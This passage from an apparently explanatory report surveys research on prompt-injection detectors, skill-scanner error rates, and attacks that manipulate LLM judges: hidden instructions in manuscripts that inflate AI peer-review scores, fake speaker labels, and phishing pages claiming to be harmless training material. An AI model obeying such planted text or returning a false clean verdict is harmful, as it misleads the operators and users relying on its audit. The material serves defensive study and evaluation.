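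A designer can test an instruction by having a person and a model apply it separately to the same examples. Sanko and Tian did this with Claude Opus 5.5 and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. An early version of their instructions gave a kappa of 0.67. They studied the disagreements, added the three ordered questions, and reached 0.80 on new examples. Kappa for judging whether an instruction applied only in certain situations rose from 0.17 to 0.75. Low agreement suggests that the wording is unclear, which a better model may not fix.

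The instruction requires evidence so that a person can check the verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues' evaluator must also cite lines from the skill or the sandbox records, but they note that a citation doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Distinguishing observed, instructed and merely mentioned actions makes errors easier to spot, because a reviewer can compare each claim with the cited line or record.

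A fixed output format lets other software read an auditor's answer and reject it if something is missing. ClawScan gives its judge a prompt template and can supply a schema, a file that specifies which fields the answer must contain. ClawHub also checks an inspection receipt, which lists the files the judge inspected and includes a random challenge created for that run. ClawHub rejects the receipt if details of the run are missing or inconsistent. This guards against a judge that returns a well-formatted verdict without opening the required file.

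The format should also keep the verdict separate from the severity rating. Yang and colleagues found cases in which a scanner correctly identified malicious behaviour but rated its severity too low to block the skill. If the judge has to state explicitly whether the skill is malicious, the operator can notice when a mild rating conflicts with that verdict.

Finally, a judge needs an "uncertain" verdict and a clear rule for when to use it. Truong-Le and colleagues' system could refer difficult cases to a person, but it referred none of the 140 test skills. One of its false alarms was research-lookup, a research tool. The tool's sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35. Its installation command was rated benign with 100% confidence in one finding and an attack with 92% confidence in another. The system still classified the skill as malicious, with a score of 92. Under the example instruction,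 the conflicting findings would have called for a verdict of "uncertain", and the judge could have asked a reviewer to confirm that the installer came from the tool's real vendor.

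## How accurate are scanners on content unlike their training data?

Truong-Le and colleagues tuned and tested their auditor on skills from the same three collections, so the test skills probably resembled the tuning skills. Many published accuracy figures have this weakness. An auditor in use also has to judge material unlike anything its developers had, and its error rates on that material can be very different.

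The most detailed evidence concerns prompt-injection detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them and two LLM judges on the text that an agent's tools return. Developers usually choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks, and Liu wanted to know whether a good score on one of them, BIPIA, means that a detector will protect an agent. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Liu gives the example of Mozilla.ai, which relied on BIPIA when it compared nine open guardrails in 2025 and concluded that a detector called PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

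### Replaying an agent's tool calls

To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks described earlier, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, does too. A program can therefore make the calls without a language model and record what the tools return. Every output is harmless because nobody has planted attacks in the simulated mailboxes and databases. Liu collected 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

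Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the same calls. For example, a calendar lookup might first return a dentist's appointment, then return the same appointment with an instruction to the agent in its description. Liu labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching outputs for the attack's text, but AgentDojo reformats long text, so that method labeled every output containing one common attack as harmless.

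AgentDojo includes attacks and places to insert them, but τ-bench has neither. Liu therefore inserted 62 attacks from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, into τ-bench's product names, which outside sellers would write on a real marketplace. InjecAgent's developers did not work on either of the other benchmarks.

### Why Liu measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate

An agent reads many more harmless tool outputs than malicious ones, and a single false alarm can stop its work. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation, which PIGuard gives the maximum score of 1.00. An agent that discards flagged outputs would therefore fail the task even though nobody had attacked it.

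Small error rates also add up over a task. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that it interrupts a task with $n$ outputs is:

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

AgentDojo's tasks have an average of 3.5 outputs, so with a false-positive rate of 30%, the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would be stopped. ProtectAI v2, a popular open detector, flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% and would have stopped 59.8%, somewhat fewer than the formula predicts, because its false alarms were more concentrated in certain tasks. A false-positive rate of 1% would stop only about 3.5% of tasks of this length.

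Liu therefore set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless outputs, and then measured recall. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacks in the main AgentDojo test but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Many of those harmless outputs scored so high that flagging only 1% required a threshold above nearly all the attacks' scores, and recall fell to 2.1%.

The comparison still makes the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Liu set each threshold using the same harmless outputs that appear in the test. An operator would have to choose a threshold in advance.

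### The best detector depends on the benchmark

The table shows nine of the fifteen detectors and both judges. All figures are percentages. The false-positive rates are for default thresholds, and Liu doesn't report them for the judges on AgentDojo's clean outputs.

| Scanner | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall at 1%, AgentDojo | Recall at 1%, τ-bench | Recall at 1%, BIPIA |
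|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
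| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5, 7B) | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama 3.1, 8B) | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks but catches little more than a third of the attacks on BIPIA. The results for Prismor and Sheltron show that a good score on one agent benchmark is a poor guide even to performance on the other.

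Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which could easily be chance with only fifteen detectors.

The false-positive rates were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. But an operator can't estimate them by testing a scanner on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in the two agent benchmarks.

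A scanner can score much lower on other benchmarks than in its developer's own test. At a 1% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private test, but 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on τ-bench and 10.4% on BIPIA. Meta trained it to find explicit attempts to override instructions. AgentDojo's attacks resemble these but most of BIPIA's don't, which probably explains part of the drop.

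The judges received the user's request and the tool output, and had to decide whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. They caught about 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors. The Llama result on AgentDojo is especially uncertain, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determined its threshold. Both judges are small models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well a leading model could answer the same question.

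### Does the form of the training data explain the results?

According to Liu, a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. An attack can appear in a short prompt, a full email or a structured database record, and a detector that recognises it in one may miss it in another.

PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's developers used only the training half, as is standard. But both halves come from the same generator, and their attacks appear in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks when Liu tested it on both halves and 95.1% on the test half alone. The high score therefore shows that PIGuard can detect new attacks in the kinds of emails and tables it was trained on.

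A comparison within τ-bench suggests that training on an attack's wording doesn't help a scanner much when the attack appears in an unfamiliar context. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. When Liu placed the attacks in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to show a small effect, and those nine may have been easier to detect for some other reason, but a large benefit from having seen the wording would probably have been visible.

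Horizon-Labs's results support the same explanation. Its training set includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses, and it led on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks in those datasets, but the search detected only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases.

This evidence is suggestive, but nobody trained the same detector on the same attacks in two forms. Horizon-Labs is also larger than PIGuard and processes up to 2,048 tokens, while PIGuard processes only the first 512, so it could have missed some attacks that came later in the output. That can't be the main reason for its 2.1%, though, since it caught 73.1% at the default threshold.

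Some detectors also fit this explanation poorly. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, though its documentation doesn't mention such training. The form of the training data seems to matter a great deal, but operators can't rely on it to predict a detector's performance, so they still have to test the detector on the material it will screen.

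The way software presents a text also affects the score. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold, with almost the same recall. Even with this change, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Attacks that most scanners missed

Attacks also differ in their goals. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. Some of BIPIA's attacks instead give the model an unrelated, harmless task. For example, an email might tell the assistant reading it to recommend a pasta shape. PIGuard caught 93% of these attacks, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other scanner caught more than 20%.

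The Qwen judge caught 69% of the attacks in one of BIPIA's two code groups and 61% in the other, but only 1% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt asked about actions and tasks the user hadn't requested, so the wording may have led the judge to miss changes to an answer. Liu tried only one prompt, so the results don't show how much a different question would help.

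Every attack in the study came from a fixed public template. Liu treats the recall figures as upper bounds because an attacker who knew which detector was in use could change the attack to avoid it. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, but they do depend on the simulated tool outputs, which are tidier than real web pages and long documents. Liu also left out commercial detectors that are available only as a paid service. Liu, the sole author, used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, but has published the scripts so that others can check every number.

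### How trigger words cause false alarms

The harmless tool outputs in Liu's test contained no instructions. Over-defence is a different problem, in which attack-like words in harmless text set off the scanner. Li and Liu (2024) created a widely used test for it, NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They listed words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, such as a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. After further checks, the test had 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

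Every NotInject prompt is harmless, but the four open detectors that Li and Liu tested in 2024 each flagged more than 40% of them. When ProtectAI v2 processed the question about the code warning, most of its attention went to the word "ignore".

Li and Liu also trained a detector to avoid this error. They ran the detector on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and added the texts to the training data. According to Liu, their detector, InjecGuard, returns the same scores as PIGuard. So the detector that gave a password confirmation the maximum score had already been specifically trained to avoid false alarms, but on sentences rather than tool outputs.

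In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested five detectors on the 113 harmless NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words each, with and without those words. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts without the trigger words |
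|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

This table doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that inserting a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. Each trigger-word prompt contains three such words, and the ordinary prompts in the first column are different texts, so something other than the trigger words may account for part of the gap.

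Removing the words is a better test because the rest of the text stays the same. Removing them cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms by more than half but Lakera Guard's by less than a fifth, so something else in the prompts must have caused most of Lakera Guard's. Fmops and Deepset flag so much ordinary text that they're of little use. Liu excluded both from the fifteen-detector study because they flagged every harmless passage from software documentation.

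Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Reconstructed* that three larger guard models, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, also flagged more NotInject prompts as the number of trigger words rose from one to three. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of these prompts. It compares how likely the whole text would be if it were safe with how likely it would be if it were unsafe, which may make it less sensitive to individual words.

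However, a scanner that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on NotInject, so the result doesn't show whether LLaDA-Guard can detect injections. Lek and colleagues trained it to recognise harmful content. It flagged about 12% of another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

A text's position can also cause errors. Li and colleagues tested language models trained to resist injection. They gave each model two harmless exam questions in one prompt. One kind of training raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 0.5% to 6% on the first question and from 4% to 90% on the second. Attacks in the training data often follow a legitimate request, so the model had probably learned to refuse whatever comes later.

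### Harmless text about security

NotInject's prompts are artificial, so they may not reflect how people write about security. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) therefore uses 872 harmless prompts on security, instructions and model behaviour, taken from public collections of conversations. It adds 600 more that were written for the test and resemble attacks more closely. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

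Shire and Kim trained three detectors. The best had an F1 of 0.988 on test data similar to its training data, where it flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31.4% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48.1% of the specially written ones. Shire and Kim chose the prompts in the last two groups to be difficult, so those rates don't predict how often the detector would be wrong in ordinary use. But they matter for an auditor that receives many submissions about security.

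Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, about a third of the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would still have flagged them. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. With F1 at that level, the lowest false-positive rate they could reach averaged 22.6% over five training runs.

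Shire and Kim then added harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated the false alarms on the specially written prompts but left many on the public ones. They haven't tested whether training examples closer to the public prompts would help. Their result fits Liu's explanation, because the training mostly corrected errors on text that resembled the new examples.

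Simple rules that match common attack wording did no better. They caught 3.5% of the attacks in the standard test but flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts, which discuss attacks without attempting them.

Unfamiliar subjects can make a scanner miss more attacks or flag more harmless text, and an average across subjects can hide both problems. A second detector that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, though this rate varied widely between training runs.

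### Error rates of skill scanners

Skill scanners make similar mistakes, even though developers built some of them specifically for skills. Truong-Le and colleagues ran four scanner configurations on the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they used to test their own system:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | Recall | False alarms, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 0.33 | 17 |
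| YARA | 73 | 0.91 | 49 |
| Cisco's scanner, default | 73 | 0.91 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 0.85 | 40 |

The first two are general tools for finding suspicious code, so their poor results are unsurprising. Cisco developed its scanner for skills, but the default version flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The researchers counted a skill as malicious if this version raised at least one alert, a rule they had chosen on a separate set of skills. The median number of alerts was one for both malicious and harmless skills, so no cutoff could have separated the two groups well.

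Adding a language model made the results worse on both counts, but the comparison isn't a fair test of whether models help. The researchers used Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that can run on a company's own computers, and a larger one might have done better. For this version, they also used the scanner's own verdict instead of counting alerts, which could explain why it missed more malicious skills. In one case, the scanner reported several medium-severity findings about a malicious skill but still rated it safe.

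*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, ran SkillSpector on 107 of its own skills, plugins and sets of configuration files with the language model turned off. SkillSpector reported 276 findings of high or critical severity. The firm read them all and judged 269 to be false alarms. The other seven were accurate, including one about an old skill that told the agent to read a file of passwords, but none revealed anything malicious.

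Many of the false findings came from documentation and test files, or from skills that quoted an attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. SkillSpector also flagged the firm's own security tools because they contained the patterns they were supposed to block. The count of 269 excludes 5,174 alerts that a single rule raised on software packages bundled with two plugins. The firm counted those alerts separately and didn't review them.

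Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills. SkillSpector's default recommendation would have let four through. The firm instead blocked any skill with a high or critical finding, which stopped nine of the ten but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items (38%). The tenth sent private settings to an outside server using JavaScript, and SkillSpector doesn't trace data flow in that language. The firm wrote the planted skills and judged the findings itself, so this was an informal test, not an independent measurement.

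### What the error rates mean when attacks are rare

A scanner's precision falls when malicious submissions are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 skills. The general formula is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

Here, $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $p$ is the share of submissions that are malicious.

If 1% of submissions were malicious, 10,000 submissions would include 100 malicious ones and 9,900 harmless ones. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true share on most marketplaces. Truong-Le and colleagues' full system has a recall of 0.85, so it would catch 85 of the malicious submissions. It raised 5 false alarms on 60 harmless skills, and at that rate it would also flag 825 of the harmless submissions. About 9% of its 910 flags would be correct.

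The same calculation for Cisco's scanner gives much lower precision:

| Scanner | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 85 | 825 | 9.3% |
| Cisco's scanner, default | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 85 | 6,600 | 1.3% |

Cisco's default version would catch six more malicious skills than the full system but raise 4,620 more false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about 61 of its flagged skills to find a malicious one, compared with about 11 for the full system.

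These figures are rough because the test included only 60 harmless skills. The full system's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 18%, which would make its precision roughly 19% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end. The rate could also change on skills from other sources, as the detectors' rates did when Liu tested them on tool outputs instead of prose.

If the full system caught all 100 malicious skills with the same number of false alarms, its precision would rise only from 9.3% to 10.8%. For half of its flags to be correct at the current recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.9%. A test on 60 harmless skills is too small to show that a scanner has reached that rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 5%. It would take about 300 harmless skills with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that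 the rate was under 1%.

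## Can a submission manipulate the auditor that reads it?

Most of the attacks in these tests targeted an agent or its user, but an attacker can also write text aimed at the auditor. Unlike a phrase list or a small detector that only produces a score, an LLM judge can follow instructions, so it may treat a sentence in the submission as an order from the marketplace that runs the judge.

Suppose the author of the recipe converter keeps the step that uploads the user's recipes and adds a note addressed to security scanners. The note could lead the judge to treat the skill as already approved and return a clean verdict. It could also lead the judge to omit the upload from its report while still listing a few minor problems, which would make the report look thorough. Or it could cause the judge to stop before opening the file that contains the upload step.

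An attacker may also gain if the audit produces no verdict. The note could make the judge refuse the task or answer in a format that the marketplace's software can't read. ClawHub labels an unfinished audit "Error", but a marketplace that published every skill without a bad verdict would publish the attacker's skill.

The most detailed measurements come from studies of models that review manuscripts or detect phishing websites. These models don't inspect skills, but they have the same weakness because they also read text written by the person they are judging.

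### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public site where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The authors had used white text or tiny fonts. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had:

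| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review, in some cases with no weaknesses mentioned | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| A review that followed a detailed outline | 3 |

The outline, the most elaborate type, listed four strengths for the model to praise and a few minor, easily fixed weaknesses for it to mention, so that the review would seem balanced.

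Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers. But the count of 18 is a minimum, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The search also covered only the phrases Lin thought to look for.

### Do hidden instructions change the review?

The first careful test suggested that the instructions found on arXiv were harmless. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to review papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected. They put each of five instructions from arXiv into two of these papers and requested ten reviews with each of four differently worded prompts. The instructions had no measurable effect on the scores.

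The researchers then wrote their own instructions and tested them on 26 papers that the conference had rejected. For the four review requests, they asked academics how they would get a model to write a review. Without hidden text, GPT-4o gave the rejected papers an average of 7.93 out of 10. One of the new instructions raised the average to 9.79 and another to 9.01. Each average covers 1,040 reviews.

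The new instructions differed from the ones on arXiv in two ways. They didn't tell the model to disregard anything, so they didn't conflict with the reviewer's request. They also began with a fake speaker label, which chat software uses to open the user's turn. In a related test, hidden text asked GPT-4o to use certain look-alike letters in its review. This worked about 90% of the time on one paper and 95% on another when the text included the label, compared with 0% and 5% without it. This supports *enclawed*'s approach of marking such labels as quoted material before the model reads them.

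The effect also depended on the model. On two of the papers, the more effective instruction raised the average score from 6.40 to 9.39 with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the average only from 7.23 to 7.78, although the researchers may not have found the best marker for that model.

A much larger test contradicts the idea that crude instructions do little. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed every paper three times: once unchanged, once with a short added text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and once with a text that did the opposite. The table shows the percentage of ratings that favoured acceptance, for six of the models:

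| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 43% of their reviews. Several models already accepted nearly everything, so the favourable text had little room to raise their ratings. The hostile text is a better test for these models, and it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 94% to zero. GPT-4o's high scores for rejected papers may similarly have hidden some of the effect of the arXiv instructions.

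Llama and DeepSeek-R1 barely reacted, but they weren't following the reviewer's instructions either. More than half of their ratings were numbers that don't exist on ICLR's scale, such as 4, so their resistance isn't useful. Keuper speculates that models that can follow instructions precisely may also be easier to manipulate.

### How models tested in 2026 resist

Newer results show that a model can follow a reviewer's instructions and still ignore a crude injection. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They added one hidden instruction to each paper, worded almost exactly like the most common one on arXiv. A person reading the page would see an ordinary copyright notice where software extracted the instruction.

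The researchers looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. They counted how many of these scores rose when it was present, and how many reached 8 or more, a level that suggests acceptance. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result across the three conferences:

| Model | Scores that rose (%) | Scores that reached 8 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
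| GPT-5.4 | 7–13 | 0.3–5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13 | 0–8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10–20 | 7–8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 36–78 | 25–68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74 | 63–69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79 | 63–71 |

The Gemini models were far easier to manipulate than GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and the newest one, from May 2026, did no better than its predecessors. Some of the small increases for the resistant models may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.4 initially scored almost every paper below 8, so its low-scoring group included good papers as well as weak ones, while the Gemini models' groups were much smaller. All the Gemini and Claude models tested were smaller, cheaper versions, so the results don't show how those companies' leading models would respond.

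The results for GPT-5 mini suggest that a model's resistance to one instruction may not extend to others. In this study, the instruction raised at most a fifth of its low scores. In Keuper's test, the share of papers it accepted rose from 54% to 100%, so at least 46% of its ratings improved. Keuper's text praised the paper instead of telling the model to ignore its instructions. It also came at the start of the user's message, directly before the paper, where a model could easily mistake it for the reviewer's own words. The low rates for GPT-5.4 may therefore show only that it has learned to ignore a well-known phrase.

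When Li, Xiong and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction had the largest effect. Its position in the paper also mattered, but repeating it didn't consistently help. The researchers tested no defences and didn't warn the models that a paper might contain text meant to influence them.

### When the conference plants the hidden text

In response, the ICLR conference's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection. Lin prefers to call this a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than misconduct. Many of the 18 papers contained nearly identical text, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Their motives probably ranged from naivety to calculation.

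One author defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI. Lin finds this defence hard to believe for the arXiv papers, because a trap meant to catch those reviewers wouldn't need to benefit the author. For example, it could ask the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the score.

In the look-alike letter test, finding those letters in a review would show the author that the reviewer had given the paper to a model. GPT-4o included them in 78% of the reviews across all 26 papers. When instructed to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem, it did so in 35%. A third kind of hidden text was meant to stop reviewers from using a model at all. It triggered GPT-4o's safety response every time, so the model offered help with a personal crisis instead of reviewing the paper. This suggests that a submission could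 also stop an unprotected auditor from reaching a verdict.

Conference organisers have also hidden prompts in submissions, to catch reviewers who use language models after agreeing not to. Some ICML 2026 reviewers had made that agreement. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that a team led by Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, put hidden prompts into every submitted paper and identified hundreds of reviewers who had broken the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by rule-breaking reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

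Atito, a researcher, told The Transmitter that she had found a hidden prompt in the copy of her own paper that the organisers of another conference, NeurIPS, had made for reviewers. She called such prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems of peer review, while Shah called them "viable and feasible".

An auditor that finds hidden text in a manuscript therefore can't assume that the author put it there. If the auditor scanned the reviewers' copies of the ICML papers, it could flag every one and wrongly accuse thousands of authors. It should scan the author's original upload or compare the two versions. The hidden request is also evidence of who added it, since a request for high scores benefits the author, while a request for odd letters helps identify a careless reviewer. But an author may also have planted a trap for an honest reason, as at least one did in Murray's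 collection, so the auditor should report what it found and where, without guessing the motive.

### Phishing pages that address the detector

Research on phishing websites comes closer to the auditor's own job, since the model's task is to recognise a deception. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands, including Amazon and Microsoft. They made 2,000 test pages by putting each of 25 messages in eight different places on each imitation. A visitor would see nothing unusual on most of these pages. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address, and had to decide whether the page was phishing.

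Without the messages, the task was easy because the addresses were random letters that no real brand would use, and all four models identified every page correctly. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful if the model said anything other than "phishing". This included refusals and answers in the wrong format, because these would also break an automated system.

Some messages gave the model a new role or told it to judge less strictly. Others tried to provoke a refusal, change the format of the answer or overload the model with pointless work. The most effective ones claimed that the page was harmless, for example because a university had made it for security training, and gave the model no order that it could ignore. With a simple prompt, such claims succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. They work because the model accepts an unproven claim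 from the party it is supposed to be checking, much as the rental applicants' models accepted Maya Chen's.

The researchers compared a simple prompt, a detailed one from earlier work and their own defence, InjectDefuser. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
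| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 64.7 | 55.4 | 36.7 |

More detailed instructions on how to examine a page helped GPT-5 a lot but made Grok worse, so they aren't a reliable defence by themselves.

InjectDefuser combines three measures:

1. **A prompt that marks the page as untrusted.** The software encloses the page's content between markers that contain an unpredictable identifier, so an attacker can't easily fake the end of the content. The prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions inside, and to treat claims about research or training only as evidence about the page. The software also splits the web address into its parts, so that the model can see which domain the page really belongs to.
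2. **Outside evidence about the brand.** The software works out which brand the page claims to represent and looks up that company's real domains. The model can then compare them with the page's address instead of relying on memory.
3. **A check on the answer.** Ordinary software confirms that the answer has the required fields and types of values. It repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

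The success rates cover all three measures together, so they don't show how much each one contributes. A good result on one model also doesn't carry over to another. InjectDefuser stopped all but five of the 2,000 attacks on GPT-5, but most attacks on Llama 4 still worked.

The attacks also worked on real phishing pages. Koide and colleagues took 25 live phishing sites that every model had identified correctly and tested nine combinations of message type and position on each. Against GPT-5, the attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time with the simple prompt and 8.9% with InjectDefuser. Both rates are higher than on the imitation pages, the second by a factor of about 30, though the mix of attacks was different. With InjectDefuser, attacks on the other three models succeeded no more often on the real pages than on the imitations, but the defense lowered the success rate against Llama 4 only from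 77.8% to 48.0%.

When the message appeared only in the web address, InjectDefuser reduced Grok's error rate from 33.5% to 8.0%, but the detailed prompt alone reduced it to 2.0%. Dividing the work into smaller questions didn't remove the problem either. In a test of 40 pages, hidden messages disrupted between 2.5% and 25% of simple decisions about whether a page asks for login details, depending on the model. If other software relies on that decision, the whole system can reach the wrong verdict.

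A defence could also reduce successful attacks just by making the model suspicious of everything. To check this, the researchers ran all three versions on 250 ordinary, little-known websites. The table shows the percentage that each model wrongly called phishing:

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
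| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 6.5 | 7.6 | 25.2 |

The defence barely changed how many false alarms GPT-5 raised, since the three versions differ by only one or two websites. Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 63 of the 250 sites with InjectDefuser, so part of its improved resistance probably came from calling more pages phishing. An operator should therefore measure false alarms again after adding a defence like this, using the model they plan to deploy.

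InjectDefuser added about 3 seconds to GPT-5's processing time for each page, bringing it to 14.65 seconds. Koide and colleagues didn't test attackers who change their messages in response to the defence. They also looked for real phishing sites with messages aimed at AI detectors and found no clear examples, so although the study shows that these attacks can work, it's not evidence that criminals use them.

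### How to protect the auditor

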